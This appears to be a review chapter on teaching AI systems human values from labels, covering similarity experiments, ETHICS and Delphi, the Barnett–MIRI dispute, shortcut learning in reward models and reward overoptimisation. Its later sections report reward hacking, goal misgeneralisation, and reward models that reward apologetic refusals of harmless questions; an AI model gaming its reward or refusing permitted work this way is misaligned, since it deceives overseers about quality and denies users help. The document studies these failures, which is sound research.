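Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations with 50 actions, each with a morality score from −3 to 3. They used these scores to compute a matrix of how similar the actions were to each other, and made corrupted versions by replacing some of the scores with random ones. Over more than 2,300 runs, agents with more corrupted matrices earned less reward and took more immoral actions. Past a certain level of corruption, they did worse than a baseline that learned about each action separately, so using inaccurate similarities can be worse than using none. However, the test favoured the theory, because the similarities were based on the morality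 scores themselves, and an agent with the correct matrix therefore had much of the answer in advance.

The main experiment used human judgements instead. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short action descriptions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". They recruited 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 people, 20 per scale, rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on popularity, and effect on social status.

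Each agent received a similarity matrix from one of 20 language models and could not change it. Sixteen of these models represent a text as a list of numbers, and the distances between lists gave the similarities. The other four, all versions of GPT, were asked to rate how similar the texts in each pair were.

An agent then had 1,000 steps to learn one of the ten scales, using 25 of the actions. At each step it chose among ten of them, picked at random, and received a reward close to the average human rating of its choice. It chose by Thompson sampling, drawing one plausible value for each available action from its current beliefs and taking the action with the highest draw. The draws vary widely for actions whose values are uncertain, so the agent sometimes tries those. Afterwards, it chose among the other 25 actions with no further learning. Actions counted as "bad" if people had rated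 them below 50 on average.

The table shows how strongly an agent's average reward on the new actions correlated with its representational alignment. For the middle column, alignment was measured only on pairs of labelled actions, and for the last column, only on pairs of one labelled and one new action.

| Scale | Labelled pairs | Labelled–new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Morality | 0.50 | 0.77 |
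| Loyalty | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.48 | −0.06 |

Nine of the ten scales fit the theory. Agents with more human-like similarities did better on new actions, and the similarities between labelled and new actions best predicted how well they did. The exception was difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities, so the average rating reflects no shared standard.

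The correlations look more statistically significant than they should. Some as small as 0.13 have reported p-values below 0.0001, which would require nearly 900 data points, so Wynn and colleagues presumably counted repeated runs with the same 20 matrices as separate evidence. In a more convincing experiment, they gradually shifted the language models' matrices towards the human one, and performance improved on every measure.

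The evidence that human-like similarities make the learning itself safer is mixed. On four scales, including morality and compassion, agents with higher overall alignment took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that the same agents took far fewer very bad actions. This is reassuring, but it also makes the count of bad actions a poor measure of harm.

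### When human similarities are not enough

Wynn and colleagues also gave one agent the human similarity matrix and another a matrix based only on the lengths of the descriptions. The length matrix is an extreme case of a classifier that relies on a surface feature. When the agents applied what they had learned about morality to new actions, the one with the human matrix made about 18 bad choices in 1,000, while the one with the length matrix made 438.

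The human matrix worked much less well on some other scales. On new actions, the agent made about 3 bad choices in 1,000 for fairness, but 410 for compassion and 398 for enjoyability. It had made fewer than 60 bad choices on each of those last two scales while learning, so a lack of good options probably doesn't explain the difference.

A single similarity score per pair of actions may not be enough, because people group the same things differently for different purposes. Two of the 50 actions are cancelling a woman's account because she wrote bad cheques and collecting a raffle prize from a charity. Someone might call both fair but say they differ in compassion. The actions came from a collection about justice, so people may have had fairness in mind when they rated similarity. An agent with perfect representational alignment can therefore still group things by the wrong feature for the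 value it has to learn.

In a last test, Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, choose the actions themselves. They listed the rewards so far in the prompt and asked for the action with the highest reward. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action per run, and the worst averaged 2.9. Representational alignment correlated only weakly with average reward, at 0.1.

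GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.40, the highest of the 20 models. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the researchers asked people how "similar" two actions were but asked GPT how "related" they were. But a chat model doesn't need to learn from 25 labels that stealing is bad, because its developers have already trained it on a great deal of text about stealing and on human preferences.

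### Learning concepts as people do

Before such models existed, Kaj Sotala proposed a more direct way to give machines human concepts. *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* (Sotala, 2015) starts from the problem that an autonomous system may have to act on concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define formally. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain forms concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. A machine built with similar mechanisms might learn similar concepts.

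*My new paper*, an online post about the proposal, explains that the aim was to build a system that could learn the concept of well-being for itself, not to give it necessary and sufficient conditions. One reader compared this to teaching somebody about the moon by pointing at it. Pointing works between people because they already agree about what counts as an object. A learner that doesn't share this understanding might think the gesture refers to the whole night sky.

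Sotala listed several obstacles. Human thought depends on having a body, some of its features are leftovers from evolution, and people form many concepts together. A robot that has never felt cold, for example, might not group a blanket with hot soup. Engineers would also need a way to compare the machine's concepts with people's, which measures of representational alignment are meant to provide. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes a follow-up project to test whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could produce the concepts people use to express moral values.

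Training systems on text has since become a more successful route. *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019) reports Sotala's example of an early system that learned to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. In doing so, it arranged words so that the step from "king" to "queen" followed a general male–female direction. Sotala noted that the system was not designed to learn as a human does, but its representation of the world ended up fairly close to people's understanding of it. The grouping came from human writing, so nobody had to copy the brain's mechanisms.

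Sotala also warned that such a model could be dangerously wrong even if it looked right. For example, it might capture that people value happiness but not how happiness relates to freedom.

### Pleasantness rankings and moral verdicts

The first large tests of whether text-trained models could learn moral labels came in 2020. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) released ETHICS, a data set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. For the well-being part, workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and said which would be more pleasant for a typical person in the United States. For example, eating an apple that turns out to be sour is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent pod that turns out to be sour. The sentences are almost identical, so a model has to know something about apples and detergent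 to rank them.

Hendrycks and colleagues used these rankings to train language models to score each scenario, with the same Bradley-Terry method used to train reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. The researchers filtered the examples in the "hard" test to remove superficial cues.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
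| Word averaging (ignores word order) | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3, shown only a few examples | 73.7 | 64.8 |

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same labels, but RoBERTa-large was pretrained on about ten times as much text. It scored only 5 points higher on the ordinary test but nearly 14 points higher on the hard one, where BERT-large did no better than chance. The extra pretraining seems to have changed which scenarios the model treated as alike, so that what it learned from the labels generalised further. GPT-3, which was pretrained on still more text, almost matched the best fine-tuned model on the hard test after seeing only a few examples.

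Some of the learned scores were still absurd. RoBERTa-large gave 15.2 to winning \$100,000, 14.9 to winning \$101,000 and 11.5 to winning \$101,101. It scored a half-full cup (0.2) above a half-empty one (−1.7), and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. An agent that maximised these scores would turn down an extra thousand dollars and would choose everyone's death over a severe car accident. The model had learned what kinds of event people find pleasant, but not that more money is better than less or that everyone's death includes one's own.

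In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used many more labels, training a model called Delphi on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. On new examples from the same collection, Delphi predicted the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3. It could also follow small changes in context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models needed explicit moral teaching.

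Members of the public soon found cases where Delphi failed. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it judged it reasonable to spend \$15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend \$15,000 or \$15 million, and wasteful to spend \$15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist and pro-genocidal statements with little effort. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Jiang and colleagues themselves found that Delphi had trouble with possibly unlawful actions, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. The 92.8% figure came from situations much like those in the training data, but visitors to the website had no reason to limit themselves to similar situations.

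*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that Delphi at best reproduces what a poll of its labellers would have found, an objection that would apply even if it had made no such mistakes. With better concepts, a model can apply its labellers' opinions to new situations more faithfully, including opinions that are prejudiced or mistaken.

### What newer models change

Millions of people were already using chatbots and similar systems as decision aids when Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Developers no longer need a special collection of 1.7 million judgements to get sensible verdicts on everyday cases. The nine chat models in Wynn and colleagues' last test almost never chose an immoral action, though their prompts contained no such collection.

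Success on everyday cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. They found that the tests mainly checked whether a model matches human judgements of curated scenarios, and they argue that this may miss the moral reasoning a model needs in real use.

ETHICS shows how curation makes a test easier. Hendrycks and colleagues left out divisive topics and removed examples people disagreed on, so that each remaining example had a clear answer. They also collected about 1,000 contentious cases to test whether models were less confident about them than about clear ones. The best of three models scored 69%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Those models are old, but a newer model's high score on clear cases would not show that it can recognise unclear ones.

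Curated tests can also hide differences between teachers. ETHICS used English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked people in India to judge the everyday morality examples, their answers matched the labels 93.9% of the time. The remaining 6.1% probably includes some real differences in values as well as mistakes, and a model that scored 100% would have learned the first group's answers to those examples. *JETHICS* (2025) follows the same five categories in Japanese, so researchers can test a model against another set of teachers.

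Pretrained concepts help an agent classify some outcomes that nobody has labelled for it. A language model has been trained on text explaining why Yudkowsky's example of a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces would be worthless, so it can probably classify such a smiley correctly without a new label. Pretraining helps less with outcomes that no one has written about. An agent's concepts can also change after it has learned from the labels, which causes separate problems.

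### The dispute over Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 makes human values look easier to specify than MIRI had thought. His argument depends on distinguishing three achievements: an AI understands human values, its makers have an explicit function they can use to evaluate any outcome, and an AI tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly. Barnett calls the second achievement solving the value identification problem. An AI's understanding is not enough to provide the function, because the AI could lie or refuse to answer. Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never doubted that a very capable AI would understand human values, but he argues that they expected the function to be hard to obtain.

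Barnett has good textual evidence for this. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett says that by 2023 anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected later models that also accept images to serve as an adequate "human value function".

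Researchers on MIRI's side reply that the hard part was always getting human values into the agent's goals, not getting the agent to know them. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because the goals have to capture all of it, and a good description elsewhere in the system isn't enough. Ordinary training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but an agent with the wrong goals can predict the world just as well as one with the right goals.

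Some critics added that a program could also get human judgements by telephoning a stranger and asking what is good, and that nobody would call that progress on alignment. The comparison is unfair because a stranger knows little about the decision and can't answer thousands of questions an hour, whereas engineers can build a language model into the agent so that it can consult the model about every plan.

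Barnett claims that one of two hard problems has become much easier, and that people who once described both as hard should say so. He answers the main reply to his argument by pointing out that he never claimed GPT-4 cares about human values. He also rejects the demand for a function that is better than human judgement. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish fails because it leaves out that she should be alive and unhurt. The wisher would have supplied that information if asked, so a function with ordinary human judgement would have been enough.

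A year later, Barnett restated the argument in terms of behaviour. He says that around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually do what their users meant. This claim is stronger than saying that the models know what users meant. It also bears on whether they care, although a system can follow instructions without sharing the user's values.

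Barnett seems to be right about the history, since Soares would hardly have called the rating of outcomes an open problem if motivation had been the only difficulty. Barnett's conclusion about the present is less secure, because "nearly as reliable as an average person" describes answers to questions that people think of asking. An agent that searches for the highest-rated outcome will need ratings for other outcomes too, and with RoBERTa-large's scores that search would have stopped at \$100,000. Human-level judgement can also fail where a person's would. If a language model is given only the report that the operator's friend is safe, it can share all of the operator's values and still approve of abandoning the friend.

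## Labels that fit more than one rule

A value model can be wrong even if every label is correct and the classifier fits them all. This happens when several rules fit the labels and the classifier learns the wrong one. Soares calls such errors unforeseen inductions and introduces them with an old story about tanks.

In the story, researchers wanted an algorithm to recognise photographs of woods with a tank hidden among the trees. They photographed the empty woods on one day and the woods with tanks on the next. The classifier did very well, even on photographs the researchers had withheld from training, but it did badly on new ones. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

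### Did it happen?

The story about the neural network trained to detect tanks is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many versions of it and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and what the network had learned. Soares cites a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend" and tell it with the weather reversed, so that the tanks are in sunshine. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year without the word "legend". In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered whether the story came from a much-used data set, but ruled this out because the story was already in print in 1992.

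In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team's image processing removed overall brightness, so their system probably couldn't have made the famous mistake of sorting photographs by brightness.

In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on detecting tanks and suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he doesn't mention anyone checking whether this was true.

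A similar anecdote comes from a witness, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A friend of his had a machine that could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one corner of the page was enough to separate the scores, because one set tended to have a single whole note there and the other had four quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the machine was using this difference.

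### Happy people and happy-looking machines

In Soares's value-learning version, the teacher labels real cases of happy people as good and of pointless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things proclaiming their happiness are valuable. Nobody thought to include machines that imitate happiness and label them bad, so the classifier rates such machines highly and the agent may build them.

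Soares used the same figures against Hibbard's proposal, but this teacher labelled what she valued, not just signs of happiness. Soares suspects that people leave out many of the missing examples because they seem too obvious. The owner of the household robot, for instance, is unlikely to photograph a tidy room with the cat shut in the wardrobe.

### A tidy room in the dark

Suppose the owner tidies in the evening and takes her photographs of tidy rooms straight afterwards. In every one of them, the lights are on. She photographs mess whenever she finds it, with the lights on or off. Two rules then fit all 400 of her labels:

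| Room | Photographs | Her label | Rule "tidy" | Rule "tidy and lit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, lit | 200 | good | good | good |
| Untidy, lit | 120 | bad | bad | bad |
| Untidy, dark | 80 | bad | bad | bad |
| Tidy, dark | 0 | none | good | bad |

She has settled values, sees each room clearly and makes no mistakes, but her labels still don't determine how to rate a tidy dark room.

Engineers usually check a classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of training. If they set aside 100 of these photographs, a classifier that learned either rule will get all 100 right, because the withheld photographs don't include a tidy dark room either. Taking more photographs in the same way doesn't help. For any two classifiers $f$ and $g$,

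$$|\text{accuracy}(f)-\text{accuracy}(g)| \le P\big(f(o)\neq g(o)\big)$$

where $P$ is the share of outcomes, from the source that supplied the test set, on which the two disagree. Here that share is zero. Even if one photograph in 1,000 showed a tidy dark room, a test set of 100 would have a 90% chance of containing none.

A robot that learned "tidy and lit" might leave the lights on all night, which is wasteful but fairly harmless. The result would be worse if the owner had photographed mess only in the dark, because the rule "the lights are on" would then fit every label too. The robot could get a high rating by turning on the lights and leaving the clothes on the floor.

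The number of rules that fit the labels grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of room. If the photographs cover 200 of these kinds, the other 824 could each be good or bad, so $2^{824}$ rules fit every label. The network's concepts and its training procedure determine which one it learns.

### A spoon behind the head

Reward models make this kind of mistake in practice. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons. The labels came from each task's true reward function, so they were correct. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

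| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every recorded attempt. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth was worse than one 5 cm in front, and a spoon at the mouth was best. These comparisons fit the rule "the smaller the distance, the better". They also fit the rule "the lower the number, the better", where the number is a signed distance, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The reward model learned something close to the second rule, which gives a spoon behind the head a higher score than one at the mouth.

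Training a policy exposed this mistake, which was already present in the reward model. The model gave the poor feeding policy an average score of 277 and the good one 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129. Tien and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on withheld comparisons only weakly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. Some models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

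### Shortcuts in chatbot preferences

Preference data for chatbots contains many features like the lights. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a way to search for them automatically. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than 300 words", each written as a short piece of code. The system runs the code on every example and keeps the patterns that predict the labels in one part of the data and again in another.

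Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models. Most of its questions come with one preferred response and three rejected ones, so if a pattern were unrelated to the labels, about 25% of the responses containing it would be preferred. Among the safety questions, 89% of the responses that contained an apology were preferred. Among the mathematics questions, 86% of the responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were preferred. In a third group, 82% of responses longer than 300 words were rejected, which is less striking because about three quarters of all responses were rejected.

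Apologies often accompany correct refusals, much as the lights accompanied tidiness. A reward model that had learned to reward apologies could therefore score well on the safety questions. It might also reward a chatbot for apologizing and refusing to answer a harmless question, such as how to boil an egg.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so they showed only that the shortcuts are available. Their experiments on ordinary text classifiers suggest that models use some shortcuts but not others. They edited a pattern out of a text without altering its correct label and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on 9 of 10 patterns and RoBERTa on 6. On film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns the researchers could test.

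*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models by changing responses in ways that shouldn't affect which is better. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred the answer that the Declaration of Independence was signed on 2 August 1776 to the answer "July 4". Its preference flipped after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong one calling it helpful and safe. In other cases, they had GPT-4o reword the responses repeatedly until the preference changed. Such a search can show that a reward model relies on wording, but it reveals little about how often ordinary rewording would change the model's preference.

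### Correct verdicts, wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, which provides another way to check for the wrong rule. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge that picks the first "because it utilizes a bulleted list format" reaches the right verdict using a rule that will fail elsewhere.

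Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each human preference, then checked whether a judge's reasons included the decisive points. These are some of the results on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8% | 44.8% |
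| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

The judges' accuracy varies by only about 7 points, but their rate of wrong reasons varies tenfold. More capable models generally did better. Models that reason at length before answering usually gave wrong reasons less often than their quicker versions, though DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, at 29.5% for its thinking version and 24.9% for its chat version. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and if the trend has continued, the best current models make this mistake less often.

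Gemini's figure may be too low, since it graded itself against explanations it had written. A judge can also give a valid reason that the reference lacks, or write a reason that had little to do with its verdict. Still, the measure seems to capture something that accuracy misses. Lai and colleagues trained one copy of a chatbot with Qwen3-14B and another with RRM-32B. The first kept improving, while the second got much worse.

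### Robots that seem to be making progress

*Robometer* and similar systems learn to estimate progress from successful videos. Nearly everything in these videos is a step towards success, so the labels fit both "the task is going well" and "the robot is moving through the usual steps".

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found signs of the second rule in three robot reward models. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models kept raising their scores. In another, a robot poured some nuts outside a plate, and two of the three models kept raising their scores.

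Tian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of robot attempts with people's rankings. The two matched on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking things up and putting them down, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would match on 50%. The models' lack of data on contact and force might explain the low tool-use results, but Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same attempts accurately without feeling them either.

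### When the reward was right

In all the cases above, the value model was wrong. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. The coin is always on the right, so the agent can learn to run to the right instead. If someone moves the coin, the agent may run past it. The reward function would correctly give no reward for this, but a trained policy no longer uses the reward function when it acts.

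To tell the two faults apart, engineers can have the value model score the bad behaviour. A low score means the policy is at fault, and a high score means the value model is. When Tien and colleagues did this, their learned rewards gave the bad policies high scores. The repairs differ too. Engineers can correct a value model with better labels, but CoinRun's reward is already correct, so the agent has to practise on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

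The household robot in Soares's sketch can't fail the way the CoinRun agent did, because it consults its classifier each time it acts. A robot with a trained policy can have both faults at once.

### Adding the missing examples

The obvious remedy is to label outcomes on which the rules disagree. A few photographs of tidy, dark rooms, labelled good, would count against the rule "tidy and lit".

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't work. Suppose length has no effect on which chatbot response people prefer. A model can still learn to reward length if the preferred responses are longer on average, or if longer responses tend to contain more of something people want, such as useful detail. Both patterns are properties of the source, so more data from it will contain them too.

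Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the irrelevant feature. The owner could photograph the same tidy room with the lights on and off, and say that she likes both equally. During training, each member of the pair counts as the winner half the time. If the model's scores for the two differ by $m$, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

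The loss is 1.13 when the two scores differ by 2 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, when they are equal, so training pulls them together. A pair whose scores are already equal has no effect, so Moya and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs whose scores differ most. They report that these pairs reduce reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection does.

Their proofs cover a simplified model, and they applied the method to chatbots that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The main difficulty is that somebody must already suspect that the lights matter to photograph the room both ways. Soares would prefer an agent that notices such gaps itself and asks the teacher about them.

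Tian and colleagues argue that laboratories should stop throwing away recordings of robot failures. They tested whether such recordings help a reward model that uses GPT-5 to score video frames. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding pictures from real failures improved the model's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, the gain was about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt.

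These gains came from putting examples in the model's prompt, without retraining. The examples showed failures at the same tasks as the test, so the gains on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller. The model itself scored each moment, and the researchers kept the scores that agreed with people's overall preferences.

### Changing what the model can use

Engineers can also leave irrelevant features out of the value model's inputs. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Removing these extra inputs greatly improved the policy. Engineers again need to know which inputs are irrelevant, and some inputs matter only at certain times. For example, the lights don't affect tidiness, but the owner will care about them when she is asleep.

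Causal representation learning aims to separate relevant from irrelevant features without a list of which are which. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a reward model's internal description of a response into two parts. The model computes the score from the first part only, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training adjusts the description to make those predictions fail. This is meant to put features such as length in the part that doesn't affect the score.

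The gains in ordinary accuracy were small. Accuracy rose from 70.6% for a standard reward model to 72.3% on test data from the same source as the dialogue training data, and from 59.7% to 62.3% on four other dialogue data sets. The standard model did slightly better on 3 of the 13 individual tests.

The gain was much larger when the researchers planted a shortcut in the data. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained both kinds of model on the altered data. On test data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the planted phrase, and the new model's was 1.7 points lower.

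In that experiment, the labels still contained evidence against the shortcut, since a fifth of the rejected responses had the phrase and a fifth of the preferred ones lacked it. The method has less evidence to use when the shortcut is perfect. If the owner had photographed mess only in the dark, brightness alone would predict every label. A penalty on information could then just as easily remove tidiness from the first part, because tidiness is harder to detect.

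When several rules fit the same labels, the reasons given for those labels can help show which rule is the right one. If the owner writes "good, because the clothes are put away", that is evidence against a rule about lights, even if every tidy room she photographed was lit. Lai and colleagues used this idea to train judges, rewarding a judge only if both its verdict and its reasons matched the reference. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its rate of wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training it on reasons as well raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the rate of wrong reasons to 29.2%.

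Chatbots trained with the improved judge also scored higher, averaging 61.7 across eight benchmarks, against 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts alone. But few data sets include human explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons after seeing which response people had preferred. If it gave the wrong reason for a preference, the judge learned that wrong reason.

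## What happens when an agent optimises the learned values

A value model that has learned almost exactly the right rule can still lead an agent to choose badly. Engineers measure the model's accuracy on outcomes from a fixed source, but the agent chooses which outcomes to bring about, and it picks the ones the model rates highest. Some of these have high ratings because they are good, and others because the model overrates them.

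Suppose the household robot's classifier rates every tidy room 0.95 but mistakenly gives one untidy room in 1,000 a rating of 0.99. A test on 100 photographs would probably find no mistakes. If the robot compares one good plan with 10 plans that would leave the room untidy, there is a 1% chance that an untidy plan gets the highest rating. With 1,000 untidy plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The classifier is the same throughout, but the robot becomes more likely to leave a mess as it compares more plans.

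### How training changes the frequency of each outcome

When engineers train a policy instead, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let $\pi_0(o)$ be how often the starting policy leads to outcome $o$, and $\pi(o)$ how often the new one does. Training then maximises

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o)\;-\;\beta\sum_o \pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little frequency from one outcome to another can't raise the total, so $r(o)-\beta\log(\pi(o)/\pi_0(o))$ must be the same for every outcome. It follows that

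$$\pi(o)\;\propto\;\pi_0(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

The new frequency is proportional to the old frequency times the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose a robot should open one drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens another, and $\beta$ is 0.25:

| Outcome | Old frequency | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Old frequency × $e^{r/\beta}$ | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.8 | 24.5 | 4.91 | 56% |
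| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.7 | 16.4 | 2.47 | 28% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 16% |

The value model correctly rates success above both kinds of failure, but training still nearly doubles the number of wrong-drawer failures because they replace attempts in which the robot achieved very little. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the starting policy's average, which is 0.395 here.

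With a weaker penalty, $\beta$ = 0.05, success rises to 91% and wrong-drawer failures fall to 9%, so stronger optimisation eventually helps in this example. It eventually hurts if the model assigns the wrong drawer a value of 0.9, higher than the value it assigns to success. Success then rises to 41% at $\beta$ = 0.25 but falls to 15% at $\beta$ = 0.05, where 85% of attempts open the wrong drawer.

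### Over-optimised language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

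One of their two methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the responses are no better than at the start. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the bracket. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores.

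Ordinary random noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would always raise the average gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being largest among the responses with the highest proxy scores.

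Later work found similar curves under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) based the reward on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. In medical training, the score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score the policy was optimising climbed to 72%.

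*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models which reason before answering beat simpler ones on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy optimises against them. Exploiting a reward model's errors in this way is called reward hacking. Some of these errors are easy to identify. For example, the reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to favour apologies, a shortcut other researchers had found in preference data. The chatbot trained with it apologised persistently, and its training collapsed.

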